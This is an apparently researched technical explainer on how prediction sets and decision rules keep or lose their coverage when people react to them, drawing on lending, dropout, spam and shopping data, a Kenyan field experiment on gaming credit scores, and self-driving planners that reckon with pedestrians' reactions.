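People react to the published sets, the sets depend on the error threshold, and the threshold depends on how people react. The proof avoids this circularity by assuming that the listed reactions do not depend on the threshold. A developer can partly make up for this assumption by listing the best reaction to each threshold that might result.

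The method also assumes that outcomes do not change, so it covers gaming but not improvement. Csillag and colleagues call this assumption restrictive but typical of the field, and perhaps too conservative. The assumption is not always conservative, because the guarantee does not apply when the prediction itself changes the outcome, as with the bank whose risk estimates make default more likely.

### Results with simulated reactions

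Csillag and colleagues tested the method on records of students who might drop out, emails that might be spam and online shopping sessions that might end in a sale. Simulated students tried to keep "dropout" out of their prediction sets, spammers tried to keep out "spam", and sellers tried to keep out "no sale". The standard model was XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, and the team repeatedly retrained a second version on the altered data. The table gives coverage at a 90% target, with the cost-based reactions first and the random search second.

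| Data and model | Ordinary sets | New method | Average increase in set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout, standard | 57%, 49% | 90%, 92% | 1.08, 1.40 |
| Dropout, retrained | 76%, 75% | 91%, 92% | 0.52, 0.60 |
| Spam, standard | 15%, 29% | 91%, 87% | 1.06, 0.77 |
| Spam, retrained | 40%, 46% | 90%, 89% | 0.38, 0.53 |
| Shopping, standard | 44%, 47% | 89%, 88% | 0.14, 0.13 |
| Shopping, retrained | 64%, 72% | 89%, 88% | 0.08, 0.08 |

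Retraining improved the ordinary sets in every case but never brought them close to 90%. It also reduced how much the new method had to enlarge them. Enlarging the sets can make them useless. A spam filter, for example, has only two possible answers, so sets that grow by about one label probably often contain both.

These coverage figures use a stricter standard than ordinary coverage, because a case counts as covered only if the set contains the outcome under every simulated reaction. In the example with normal errors, the ordinary interval covers 74% of inflaters but only 69% of cases by this standard. In a real population where each person reacts in one way, ordinary sets would therefore have higher coverage than the table shows.

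Csillag and colleagues also varied how hard the simulated students tried, by letting the random search run for more or fewer steps than the calibration had assumed. The sets kept their guarantee when students tried less hard, but coverage generally fell below the target when they tried harder, unless the calibration had already allowed for so many steps that more made little difference. In the example with normal errors, inflating by 2 instead of 1 reduces the coverage of the wider interval from 91% to 63%. Small changes to the kind of search did little harm, but large ones broke the guarantee.

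Algorithms simulated the reactions of students, spammers and sellers to these models by altering old records. The algorithms were guided by the models' own probabilities, which real applicants rarely see. The results therefore show that the method works when the list of reactions is about right, but they don't show which reactions belong on the list.

### A field experiment in Kenya

In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) tested how real people respond to decision rules by paying 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi to satisfy them. Participants installed an app modelled on those of digital lenders, which turn phone records into credit scores. Bloomberg reported in 2015 that a scammer had gamed one such lender, using 30 SIM cards to work out its algorithm, then taking $30,000 in a day and vanishing.

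Because financial regulations ruled out real loans, the app paid people according to what it inferred about them from their phone use. Each week it offered participants one of three kinds of challenge. In control weeks they received a flat payment. In "simple" weeks they earned a randomly chosen amount for one behavior, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) per incoming call. In the last phase they could earn up to 1,000 shillings if the app classified them as, for example, high-income earners. Some participants also saw the formula and a calculator with sliders.

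The experiment used the simple weeks to measure the cost of manipulating each behavior. If a behavior pays β cents per action and the cost of changing it grows with the square of the change, the best response is to change it by β/c, where c is the cost parameter. For texts sent, c was about 0.035, so paying one cent per text should produce about 29 extra texts a week. For outgoing calls, c was 0.48, which implies about two extra calls. Incoming calls were harder to manipulate, with a c of 1.11, and average call length was practically impossible to manipulate.

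The team then compared two kinds of linear rule, each using at most three behaviors. The ordinary rule came from LASSO, a regression method that drops weak predictors. The robust rule minimized the error expected after people changed their behavior by β/c. For income, the ordinary rule paid 0.63 cents per call made, deducted 0.40 cents per text sent and added 0.07 cents per text received. The robust rule paid slightly less per call, cut the deduction for texts sent to 0.11 cents and used evening texts, which are harder to manipulate, instead of texts received.

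People at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found manipulation twice as easy as those at the 10th, so an easily gamed behavior partly measures skill at gaming. Much of the robust rule's advantage came from allowing for these differences in ability. If everyone had gamed equally, the team could have corrected either rule by lowering the base payment.

Björkegren and colleagues measured each rule's error as the typical gap (root mean squared error) between what it paid people and what it should have paid given their true characteristics. Across all the characteristics they tested, the errors were:

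| Condition | Ordinary rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Control weeks | $3.66 | $3.74 |
| Rewards, formula secret | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Rewards, formula disclosed | $4.64 | $4.13 |
| Cost model's prediction for disclosure | $7.78 | $4.02 |

When the formula was disclosed, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the ordinary rule's (p = 0.021). For income alone it was 5% lower, which could easily be chance (p = 0.495). Disclosing the ordinary rule raised the error by 23%. Switching to the robust rule at the same time limited the increase to 9.3%.

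People needed to know the formula to game it effectively. When it was secret, only 38.5% of the estimated changes in behavior went in the rewarded direction, compared with 75.4% when the team disclosed it. Even then, people gamed the ordinary rule much less than the cost model predicted. Predictions from the measured costs therefore greatly overstated the damage to that rule, although they ranked the two rules correctly.

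The experiment did not measure coverage, but we can make a rough estimate by assuming that the payment errors were normal and centred on zero. A 90% interval sized in the control weeks would then have covered about 81% of cases after disclosure of the ordinary rule and about 86% after disclosure of the robust rule. The real errors were not normal, since several targets were yes-or-no traits. The estimated drop is still much smaller than in the simulations of Csillag and colleagues, but the participants had only a week and about $10 at stake, and a determined fraudster would have more time and more money at stake.

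The 11% gain may also be larger than a typical lender would see. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) chose characteristics partly because the two rules differed enough on them, which favors cases where gaming matters (*Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, online appendix). Phone use was also a weak predictor to begin with, explaining only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence.

### Finding the costs without an experiment

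Few lenders will spend months paying people to send texts. Asking people how they think others would respond is cheaper. Björkegren and colleagues surveyed 13 experts and 158 online workers, and the correlation between the survey costs and the measured ones was only 0.30. For the seven behaviors they list side by side, the survey costs all fell between 3.8 and 5.9, while the measured costs ran from 0.035 to 3.5. Respondents barely distinguished between sending a text, which is very easy to manipulate, and getting someone else to send one on a busy day.

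According to the cost model, a rule built on even these poor estimates would achieve about four-fifths of the robust rule's improvement for income, but none of it for intelligence. The team did not try these rules on participants.

Lenders often see each applicant only once, so the team also re-estimated the costs from a single randomly chosen rewarded week per person. Averaged over many draws, the results nearly matched the full estimates (correlation 0.9987). A lender could therefore vary its rule at random across applicants instead of following the same people for months, although estimates from a single draw would be noisier than the average.

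An even simpler approach is to drop the behaviors that are easiest to manipulate, but in the team's simulations this sometimes discarded so much information that predictions got worse. The usual industry practice is to keep the rule secret and retrain it regularly. Björkegren and colleagues simulated retraining for a population in which half the people could game the rule ten times more easily than the rest. An ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people reacted to it. Retraining made it alternate between two rules, with errors of about 1,500 and 4,200, and each looked accurate on the data used to fit it. The robust rule's error was about 7. When the simulation used the difficulty of gaming measured in Kenya, retraining did better and nearly matched the robust rule after about four rounds. Further rounds made predictions of income slightly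 worse and left predictions of intelligence less accurate than before any retraining.

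## A lending model retrained until borrowers' behaviour settles

A lender whose applicants react to its model can adjust the cut-off for approval or retrain the model. *Performative Risk Control* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to adjust only the cut-off. The lender starts with a cut-off so strict that it causes no losses, then loosens it in steps small enough to keep losses under a limit even though applicants react to every step.

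### Loosening a cut-off in safe steps

The model estimates each applicant's probability of a serious payment failure. The lender approves an application automatically if that probability is at most 1 − λ, and sends the rest to human reviewers. At λ = 1, the lender approves almost nobody automatically. As λ falls, it approves more people automatically, and more of them default. The loss is the share of all applicants whom the lender approves automatically and who then default.

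In each round, the lender collects outcomes under its current threshold and works out what the loss on those data would have been at every lower threshold. It then moves to the lowest threshold that satisfies

observed loss + sampling margin + τ × (old threshold − new threshold) ≤ limit.

The sampling margin allows for chance, and the last term allows for applicants reacting to a change in the threshold. In that term, τ is the lender's upper estimate of the reaction rate, which is how much applicants' changed behaviour can alter the loss for each unit change in the threshold.

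Suppose the limit is 0.10, the sampling margin 0.01 and τ = 0.5, and the observed loss at threshold λ is 0.2(1 − λ). Starting from λ = 1, the lender solves

0.2(1 − λ) + 0.01 + 0.5(1 − λ) = 0.10,

which gives 1 − λ = 0.09/0.7 ≈ 0.13, so the threshold falls to about 0.87. Without the term for reactions, it would have fallen straight to 0.55. If reactions then turned out to be as strong as τ allows, the loss at 0.55 would be 0.7 × 0.45 ≈ 0.32, three times the limit. At 0.87 it would be 0.09.

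The next step depends on how borrowers reacted to the threshold of 0.87. If nobody reacted, the new data give the same loss curve, and the allowance for reactions only has to cover the distance from 0.87. The threshold falls to 0.78, then to 0.71, and approaches 0.55. If reactions were as strong as τ allows, the loss at 0.87 is already 0.09 and the threshold stays there.

Li and colleagues prove that, with a probability the lender chooses, the loss stays under the limit at every threshold along the way and the final loss is not far below the limit. The proof requires τ to be at least the true reaction rate. They concede that this rate is usually unknown and suggest using knowledge of the field to choose a high enough τ. A higher τ is safer but makes the steps smaller and the process longer. If the lender has too little data for the precision it wants, the procedure returns λ = 1, and no one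 is approved automatically.

### A test with simulated applicants

Li and colleagues tested the procedure on "Give Me Some Credit", a public dataset of about 150,000 borrowers, from which they drew a sample with roughly equal numbers of defaulters and non-defaulters. Simulated applicants gamed the model by lowering their predicted risk by 0.3 whenever that was enough to get automatic approval, without changing their actual repayment. The test used a limit of 0.3, 2,000 cases per round and a tolerated failure rate of 10%.

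The reaction rate in this simulation was at most 1.38. When τ was at least 1.38, the final loss was under the limit and within 0.082 of it, as the theorem guarantees. Smaller values also worked, down to τ = 0.5. The failure rate rose above 10% somewhere between τ = 0.5 and τ = 0.2. A lender that somewhat underestimates the reaction rate may therefore be safe in practice, although the theorem's guarantee would no longer apply.

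A second test used the original proportion of defaulters, about 6%, and limited the average of the worst tenth of losses instead of the overall average. This required 10,000 cases per round, because most borrowers cause no loss and so provide no information about the bad cases.

The simulation included the outcome for every borrower, which real lenders do not have. To calculate the loss at a threshold of 0.87 while the threshold is still 1, a lender needs to know whether applicants with a predicted risk of up to 13% repay, but it finds out only for those the reviewers approved. If the reviewers reject the applicants who look worst to them, the observed loss is too low and the first step is too large.

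### Calibrating at equilibrium

A lender that changes only its cut-off keeps a model fitted to borrowers who had not been exposed to it. Mahrous and Di Pietro study a lender that retrains its model until it reaches a performative equilibrium, and they examine the coverage of its prediction sets at that equilibrium.

The lending example shows where the sensitivity L comes from. A bank lends to everyone with a score of at least θ, on a scale from 0 to 1. Getting a loan can lower a person's chance of default by covering a shortfall, or raise it by adding to her debts. Moving the cut-off affects only applicants who score between the old cut-off and the new one. L is therefore the size of a loan's effect on the probability of default, multiplied by the highest density of scores. If a loan changes that probability by 20 percentage points, L is 0.2 when scores are evenly spread and 0.8 when they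 cluster so that the density reaches 4.

Suppose the bank stops retraining when its model is at a distance ε from the equilibrium model. It deploys this model, collects fresh outcomes and uses split conformal prediction to size its prediction sets, which then have 90% coverage on the data this model produces. The total variation distance between these data and the data at equilibrium is at most Lε, so coverage at equilibrium is at least 90% − Lε. With L = 0.5 and ε = 0.04, this lower bound is 88%. The result, which Mahrous and Di Pietro call the coverage transfer theorem, holds however the bank retrains, as long as the final model is within ε of equilibrium.

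In simulations with five values of L, coverage depended mainly on the product Lε. When Lε was at most 0.3, the coverage curves for different values of L stayed within 3 percentage points of one another and above the guaranteed minimum.

The proposed method gets close to equilibrium by retraining on fresh data for several rounds, then retraining for the same number again and averaging the models from the second set, which cancels much of the sampling noise. The bank then deploys the averaged model and calibrates on the outcomes that follow. In the proof, stronger feedback requires more rounds. With 10,000 outcomes in total, the formula gives 29 deployments with 344 outcomes each when Lβ/γ (the ratio that governs convergence in the theorem of Perdomo and colleagues) is 0.5, and 177 deployments with 56 outcomes each when it is 0.9. A lender that waits a year to see who defaults can't carry out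 that many deployments in either case. The formula is conservative, though. In the demand example, coverage was back to 89.7% after three retrainings.

Li and colleagues' procedure can guarantee coverage, although Mahrous and Di Pietro distinguish their own guarantee from it on the ground that a limit on average loss does not in general imply coverage. A limit on the credit loss above does not, but Li and colleagues let the user choose the loss, and one of their examples is a loss of 1 whenever the outcome falls outside the prediction set. A 10% limit on the average of that loss is a 90% coverage guarantee. The procedures differ in their target, since one protects every step for a fixed model and the other aims at the point where retraining stops.

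### Two environments that look alike

Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that once L reaches 1, no method can guarantee sets that are both valid at equilibrium and informative, meaning that they sometimes exclude an outcome. Their proof uses two environments that a lender can't tell apart.

Suppose all borrowers look the same on paper, so the lender forecasts a single default probability θ. In a pessimistic environment, the true probability is θ + ε, up to a ceiling of 1 − ε. In an optimistic one, it is θ − ε, down to a floor of ε. L is 1 in both, because raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the default rate by up to one point. Repeated retraining moves the default rate up to 1 − ε in the pessimistic environment and down to ε in the optimistic one. With a 90% target and a small ε, the only informative set that is valid at equilibrium is {default} in the pessimistic environment and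 {repay} in the optimistic one.

If the lender has 1,000 outcomes and ε is 0.0005, the two environments differ by at most one expected default per 1,000 borrowers, whatever it forecasts. That is too little to tell them apart reliably. If the lender reports {default} or {repay}, the set will almost never contain the outcome in one of the environments. If it reports {default, repay}, the set is valid but useless. A lender with more data faces the same problem with a smaller ε. The result also holds for every L above 1, because L is an upper bound and these environments also satisfy any looser bound.

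When Mahrous and Di Pietro simulated these environments, their method failed in every run with 100 outcomes, in about 74% of runs with 500, and in every run with 5,000 or more. With 5,000 or more, it nearly always failed by reporting both outcomes.

### The price of feedback below the threshold

When L is below 1, valid and informative sets are possible but require more data, because feedback magnifies errors in the baseline, as it doubled them in the demand example. If the default probability is a + Lθ when the lender forecasts θ, the equilibrium forecast is a/(1 − L). With L = 0.9, raising the baseline a from 4% to 5% raises the equilibrium forecast from 40% to 50%. To offset this tenfold magnification, the lender must estimate the baseline ten times as precisely, which requires a hundred times as much data.

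In general, the amount of data needed grows with 1/(1 − L)², so it is 4 times as much at L = 0.5 as at L = 0, about 11 times as much at 0.7 and 100 times as much at 0.9. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no informative method can improve on this rate in the worst case, and that retraining with averaging achieves it, up to logarithmic factors, if the loss is well behaved. Their method for less well-behaved losses may need data in proportion to 1/(1 − L)³, or 1,000 times as much at L = 0.9 as at L = 0.

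They also simulated a version of the demand example with L from 0 to 0.7 and recorded how many outcomes it took to bring coverage within two percentage points of the target. The results fit the formula 107/(1 − L)² + 97, which gives about 200 outcomes without feedback, 525 at L = 0.5 and 1,290 at L = 0.7. These increases are 2.6-fold and 6.3-fold, smaller than the 4-fold and 11-fold that 1/(1 − L)² alone would give, because the constant 97 does not grow with feedback.

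Their most realistic test used the same credit dataset as Li and colleagues, again with simulated manipulation. Prediction intervals calibrated on the original records fell well below 90% coverage as manipulation grew stronger. The retrained and recalibrated intervals stayed close to 90% but were much wider when manipulation was strong. The comparison gives the new method an advantage, because the baseline used no data from after the release. A lender that kept the old model and only recalibrated it on fresh outcomes might also have regained coverage, so the test can't separate the effect of reaching equilibrium from that of using fresh data.

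### What L is measured in

L depends on how one measures the distance between two models. If the bank's scores ran from 0 to 100 instead of from 0 to 1, the density of scores would be a hundred times smaller, and an L of 1.2 would become 0.012 although nobody behaved any differently. The transfer theorem would still hold, because ε would grow by the same factor and Lε would stay the same. But L = 1 does not work as a threshold for whether retraining settles, because a change of units can move L across 1 without affecting whether retraining settles.

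Mahrous and Di Pietro fix the measure of distance in advance, and their two environments offer a natural one. The model is a forecast of the default rate and the outcome is the default rate itself, so L = 1 means that the default rate changes by as much as the forecast does. A model with a hundred weights has no such natural unit, and neither does a cut-off. For those, the ratio Lβ/γ is a better guide than L alone, because its units cancel.

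The choice of distance between datasets also matters. Mahrous and Di Pietro use total variation distance, which gives an L of only about 0.6 in the version of the demand example where forecasts diverged. But they take their convergence result for retraining from Perdomo and colleagues, whose theorem requires earth mover's distance, and L is 1.5 by that measure. The two distances agree for a single yes-or-no outcome such as default. For demand, income or any other outcome without a fixed range, a lender that relied on the total variation figure could conclude that retraining is safe when it isn't.

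### Estimating L

Kehrenberg and colleagues describe obtaining a distribution map either by deploying several models and recording the data that follow each one, or by assuming a mathematical model of how people react. *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (2024) treats an assumed map as inevitably wrong to some degree, and gives an example in which the data only partly determine the map's parameters.

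Mahrous and Di Pietro recommend estimating L from pilot deployments. Suppose a lender randomly assigns 2,000 similar borrowers to two equal groups, treats one group as having a 10% risk of default and the other a 20% risk, and sets interest rates accordingly. If 12% of the first group and 16% of the second default, the default rate rises by 0.4 percentage points for each percentage point added to the forecast. But the 95% confidence interval for this estimate runs from about 0.1 to 0.7, so the main project could need from 1.2 to 11 times the normal amount of data.

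Even a large pilot gives only a lower bound on L, because it compares just two models, while L is the strongest reaction between any two models the lender could deploy, including ones it would never choose. A lender can therefore have an L above 1 but see only mild feedback in practice.

### What a worst case means for one lender

The impossibility theorem shows that for any amount of data, there is some environment in which the lender fails, but that environment may depend on the amount of data. With ε fixed at 0.0005, a lender that forecasts a default rate of 0.1% for 20,000 borrowers should see about 30 defaults in the pessimistic environment and about 10 in the optimistic one, which is enough to tell them apart.

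The theorem also concerns equilibrium, which is very far away in these environments. Each retraining moves the forecast by 0.05 percentage points, so a lender that starts at 5% in the pessimistic environment would need about 1,900 retrainings to reach 99.95%. If it stops at 5%, the default rate is 5.05% in one environment and 4.95% in the other. Its forecast is then almost exactly right and the set {repay} has about 95% coverage in both environments, so the lender doesn't need to know which one it is in.

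I therefore read L ≥ 1 as a reason not to retrain automatically, rather than as proof that a particular lender can't have useful prediction sets.

Mahrous and Di Pietro conclude instead that such a lender should weaken the feedback by limiting how strongly predictions change its decisions. That would also help, and it works even for lenders that have to keep retraining because the economy is changing anyway.

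### Coverage before equilibrium

The first step of the transfer theorem holds for any L and any model. If a lender calibrates on fresh outcomes from its current model, its prediction sets have 90% coverage for as long as it keeps that model and people keep reacting the same way. As few as 99 outcomes are enough. The 1/(1 − L)² penalty applies only to coverage at equilibrium.

In the demand example, coverage fell to 74% after the first release. If the company leaves the forecast at 2 and recalibrates on the new outcomes, coverage returns to 90% at once, but the interval widens from 2 ± 1.645 to about 2 ± 2.28. Retraining to equilibrium then gives the same coverage with a narrower interval, 4 ± 1.645.

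This only works if people react to the forecast and not to the prediction set. Mahrous and Di Pietro assume this by making their distribution map depend only on the model. If the lender approves everyone whose prediction set excludes default, recalibrating changes who gets a loan, so it amounts to another deployment. Outcomes also have to arrive before the lender replaces the model. If the lender applies old prediction sets to a new model's predictions, or calibrates the new model on the old model's data, 90% coverage is no longer guaranteed. In the second case, coverage falls short of 90% by at most L times the distance between the two models.

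### When retraining never settles

An equilibrium may be too hard to find, or may not exist. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) examines what happens when the ratio ρ = Lβ/γ is near 1. Just below 1, the number of retraining rounds grows like 1/(1 − ρ). Just above 1, finding a stable model to high precision is in general as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium of a game, a problem with no known efficient method.

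Farina and Perdomo (2026) point out in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* that no finite L exists when a cut-off makes the data change abruptly, as the school counselors' cut-off can. The bank example avoids this because its scores are spread out, so moving the cut-off slightly affects few people. If a thousand applicants shared exactly the same score, moving the cut-off past it would change a thousand decisions at once.

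A lender can still reach a weaker kind of stability by choosing at random among several models. A mixture of models is stable if no single model would have had a lower average loss on the pooled data that the mixture produced. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that this randomising works without assuming continuity. Farina and Perdomo reduce the required number of deployments to roughly the number of model parameters times the logarithm of the desired precision. They also prove that if ρ is at most 1 and the loss is well behaved, averaging the models in such a mixture gives a single stable model.

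Stability of this kind does not guarantee that the stated uncertainty is right. In the earlier jump example, the forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 49% and 51% has an average squared error of 0.258, while the best single forecast on the pooled outcomes would have scored 0.25. That mixture is almost stable, although each of its forecasts is far from the outcome frequency that follows it.

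### Borrowers the lender never observes

Everything so far assumes that the lender sees the outcome of every case. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, examine retraining when the lender sees outcomes only for the applicants it accepted. They prove that retraining can then produce a model as far from the right one as the range of available models permits, even if no applicant changes their behaviour in response to the model.

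In one example, every applicant would repay. The model has one adjustable weight, so it can rate a minority of 10% above the other 90% or equal to them, but never below them. With complete data, the best choice is to rate both groups equally and accept everyone. A lender that starts by slightly favoring the minority accepts only them, sees that they all repay, and raises their rating as far as the model allows. It never finds out that the other 90% would have repaid too.

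One remedy is to assume a range of possible repayment probabilities for each rejected applicant, based on accepted applicants with similar features, and to train the model to minimise an upper bound on the loss within that range. The width of the range depends on how quickly the repayment probability can change as features change. Under a fixed cut-off, the lender can't learn this from accepted applicants alone, because it has no outcomes for the applicants it rejects. Accepting a small group at random provides some of these missing outcomes.

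Valdrighi and colleagues tested this in a lending simulation built on credit score data, with 400 rounds of 100,000 applicants each. Loans raised the credit scores of likely repayers and lowered those of likely defaulters. The cautious method came closest to the performance of a lender that could see every outcome, and it still did well when its assumption about how quickly repayment changes was 50% too high or too low. Another method, designed to converge faster by reusing data from earlier deployments, performed almost exactly like naive retraining on accepted applicants, because the older data also lacked outcomes for rejected applicants.

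Missing outcomes also limit which borrowers the calibration applies to. If the lender calibrates on accepted borrowers, the 90% applies to borrowers like them. It may not hold for people just below the cut-off, whom the lender would have to consider next if it wanted to loosen its rule.

### Learning from data the model has already changed

Lenders often try a model in one region before using it everywhere. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) study how well a model repeatedly retrained on such a pilot group will work for the whole population. They derive upper bounds on how much worse it can do than the best available model. They assume little about how people react except that small changes in the model or the data have limited effects.

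The bounds get looser as the share of people in the pilot who react grows, and with each retraining on the altered data. If feedback is strong, the bounds grow exponentially with the number of retrainings. In the worst case, people in the pilot behave as the model predicted while everyone else does the opposite. The model then looks better to the lender after each retraining but fails when it is released.

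Rodemann and colleagues conclude that the model fitted before anyone reacted has the tightest guarantee. They still find the altered data useful for estimating how many people will react. If 300 of 10,000 pilot customers change their behavior, the share in the population is probably below about 3.3%, if the pilot customers are representative. Observing several rounds makes the estimate more precise, which tightens the guarantee for the original model.

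This advice differs from the result in the demand example, where the original model was the worst and every retraining halved the error, because the lender observes different data. In the demand example, the company retrains on fresh outcomes from the whole market, which reacts the same way every time. Rodemann and colleagues consider a group drawn once, whose reactions may differ from everybody else's. The original model may also have a tighter guarantee, meaning a better worst case, even if it does worse than a retrained one on most real populations.

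The bounds are loose in practice. Rodemann and colleagues illustrate them with German labor market records for 60,147 people who lost their jobs in 2012, of whom 1,816 had at least one changed feature 14 days later. They treat these changes as reactions to a model's predictions and calculate that the model's logarithmic loss could be about 0.3 higher in the population than on the training data, with 0.29 of that coming from the reactions. For comparison, a forecaster who always says 50% has a loss of 0.69. The records contain no actual predictions, so the changes may have had other causes.

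A second simulation models an employment agency that gives job training to the people with the highest predicted risk of staying unemployed, and assumes that the training always works. As the share of people trained rose from 1% to 50%, the bound on the model's error also rose. An agency that helps more people therefore has a weaker guarantee for its next predictions, even though the training succeeds every time.

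## Self-driving vehicles that plan around people who react to them

A lender can restore the coverage of its prediction sets by recalibrating them on fresh outcomes, as long as borrowers react to the forecast and not to the set. A self-driving vehicle can't rely on recalibration in the same way, because it uses its prediction sets to decide where to drive. If the set around a pedestrian changes, the vehicle takes a different path, and the pedestrian may react to that path within seconds.

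### A safety radius around each predicted position

Lindemann, Cleaveland and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Planning in Dynamic Environments using Conformal Prediction*, built a planner that surrounds each pedestrian with a calibrated safety radius. The first version of the paper appeared in 2022. The method has three steps:

1. Train a neural network on recorded paths to predict where pedestrians will go.
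2. For each future moment, use split conformal prediction to set a radius from the errors on other recorded paths, meaning the distances between predicted and actual positions.
3. Plan a route that keeps a fixed safety distance from every point within that radius of the predicted position.

If the pedestrian is within the radius of her predicted position, the vehicle is at least the safety distance away from her. This could fail at any time step of a drive, so the planner divides the tolerated failure rate among the steps. With a 5% failure rate and 20 time steps, each step may fail only 0.25% of the time, and with 2,000 calibration paths the radius is the 1,996th smallest error. Errors grow as forecasts reach further ahead, so the vehicle replans at every step from the latest positions.

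In a simulated scene with three pedestrians, 498 of 500 test paths (99.6%) stayed within the radii at every step, above the 95% target. In 100 runs through an intersection with four pedestrians in CARLA, a driving simulator, the car broke the safety distance once. The pedestrians' paths in both tests came from data collected beforehand, so the pedestrians could not react to the vehicle.

For their guarantee to hold, Lindemann and colleagues also assume that the vehicle's actions "do not change the distribution" of other people's paths. They consider this approximately true of a car that drives conservatively and produces "socially acceptable trajectories which do not change the behavior of pedestrians", but acknowledge that a robot that comes too close to a pedestrian would violate the assumption. As a partial remedy, they suggest enlarging the radius so that it stays valid for every distribution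 within some distance of the original one. But to choose that distance, an engineer has to know how strongly people react.

Pedestrians may also change their behavior for reasons unrelated to the vehicle. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) study behavior changes that accompany changes in an observable factor, such as traffic density or visibility. Their planner observes that factor, generates synthetic paths to match, and calibrates on those paths with an allowance for the generator's errors. In simulations of such changes, their planner had fewer safety violations than the original conformal planner. The method addresses drift from outside causes, but the factors it observes don't include the vehicle's own driving.

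### How the radius changes the radius it needs

Suppose a car starts with a cautious radius of 2 metres. It passes pedestrians at a wide distance, and they mostly walk on as predicted. After many such encounters, a radius of 0.6 metres would have covered 90% of them. If the car adopts that radius, it can take a shorter route that passes closer to people. Some of them now step aside or slow down, which the predictor did not forecast, and the errors grow beyond 0.6 metres. The car then needs a larger radius, but that would change its driving again.

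Huang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation*, try to resolve this circularity by simulation before the robot moves. The robot first plans as if its predictions were perfect. It then simulates a crowd reacting to that plan, measures the prediction errors, sets new radii and replans. It repeats this until the plan and the radii stop changing or it reaches a limit on the number of rounds. The planner penalises large changes between rounds to keep the plan from swinging back and forth.

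Adaptive conformal prediction, which adjusts its sets as errors occur, guarantees only long-run average coverage. Huang and colleagues object that a robot in a crowd can't wait through a long warm-up period, and their method avoids this weakness. But if their method stops before the plan has settled, the robot executes a plan whose radii were computed from reactions to the previous plan. The accuracy of the radii also depends on how realistically the simulated people react.

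### A margin for the planned change

*Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) adds a margin to cover the pedestrian's reaction to the next plan before the car carries it out. In each episode, the car follows one fixed plan through many encounters and records how far people stray from their predicted paths. It uses these errors to calculate the radius that was needed under that plan, then chooses a new radius and makes a new plan for the next episode.

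The margin depends on two sensitivities. The first is the most a pedestrian's path can move when the car's controls change by one unit. The second is the most the controls can change when the radius changes by one unit. Their product is the gain, κ. If κ is 0.2, changing the radius by 1 metre moves a pedestrian's path by at most 20 centimetres.

Let r be the old radius, q the radius that the latest data call for, and r′ the new one. The new radius is safe if it covers the measured errors plus the largest possible reaction to the change:

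r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

The new radius appears on both sides because a smaller radius means a bigger change in driving, which requires a bigger margin. If the radius is shrinking, |r′ − r| is r − r′, so the condition becomes r′ ≥ q + κr − κr′. Collecting the terms in r′ gives (1 + κ)r′ ≥ q + κr, and the smallest safe radius is

r′ = (q + κr)/(1 + κ).

With a measured radius of 0.6 metres, an old radius of 2 metres and a gain of 0.2, this is (0.6 + 0.4)/1.2 ≈ 0.83 metres. The radius has shrunk by 1.17 metres, so pedestrians may move up to 0.23 metres further from their predicted paths. The new radius just covers this, since 0.6 + 0.23 = 0.83. If the car had cut the radius straight to 0.6 metres, pedestrians could have moved up to 0.28 metres further, leaving the radius too small by as much as that. If the next episode gives a measured radius of 0.7 metres, the car can reduce its radius to about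 0.72 metres.

When the radius q computed from the data is larger than the old radius r, the same reasoning gives a new radius of r′ = (q − κr)/(1 − κ). For example, if r is 0.6 and q is 0.8, r′ is 0.85. The extra 0.05 beyond q covers people's reactions to the more cautious driving.

To allow for chance, the method sets the measured radius to the 940th smallest error instead of the 901st, given 1,000 encounters, a 90% target and 95% confidence. The 95% applies to each episode separately, so on average the radius should be too small for the target in at most one of every 20 episodes.

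### When the car is safe and when the radius settles

The safety guarantee holds in every episode, even if the radius never settles. It requires a first radius known to be safe, true upper limits on people's reactions, and a planner that can find a route outside the enlarged radius. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest starting with a radius large enough to be valid for any permissible driving, but in a crowded street this may leave the car no route. Lindemann's team had a similar problem at the CARLA intersection, where no feasible plan existed for the full drive unless the car could replan on the way.

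The two formulas for the new radius assume that κ is less than 1, though the algebra requires this only when the radius grows. If κ were 1 or more, each additional metre of radius could provoke at least a metre of additional reaction, so the car could never cover the reaction by enlarging the radius.

The theorem on convergence requires κ to be less than one third. It concerns r*, the radius at which the radius needed, given how the car drives, equals the one it is using, much like a performative equilibrium. Apart from measurement error, each episode multiplies the distance from r* by at most 2κ/(1 − κ), which is 0.5 for κ = 0.2, 1 for κ = 1/3, and 2 for κ = 0.5. With κ = 0.2 and measurements always accurate to within 2 centimetres, the radius ends up within 5 centimetres of r*.

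This limit is stricter than necessary for a car that starts with a radius above r*, provided its measurements are exact. Each step then shrinks the radius without taking it below r*, and multiplies its distance from r* by at most 2κ/(1 + κ), which is less than 1 for every κ below 1. The stricter limit is needed for steps that enlarge the radius, which a car starting above r* takes only because of measurement error.

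### The simulated car and pedestrian

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that shares a space with one pedestrian. According to the first version of their paper, the pedestrian walks in a straight line at a speed of 0.5 but also moves directly away from the car, faster when the car is closer. At a distance of 1, the fleeing speed is 0.5, the same as the walking speed, and at a distance of 2 it is 0.2. The predictor doesn't account for this reaction and always predicts a straight walk.

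Stale radii, based on reactions to earlier driving, were near 0.54 and lost almost all their coverage. The repaired radius settled near 0.78 and kept its coverage. The difference of 0.24 mattered this much partly because the simulated pedestrian behaves nearly the same way every time, so the prediction errors are close together and a radius slightly below them misses almost all of them. Real pedestrians vary more, so a radius that is too small by the same amount would probably lose less coverage.

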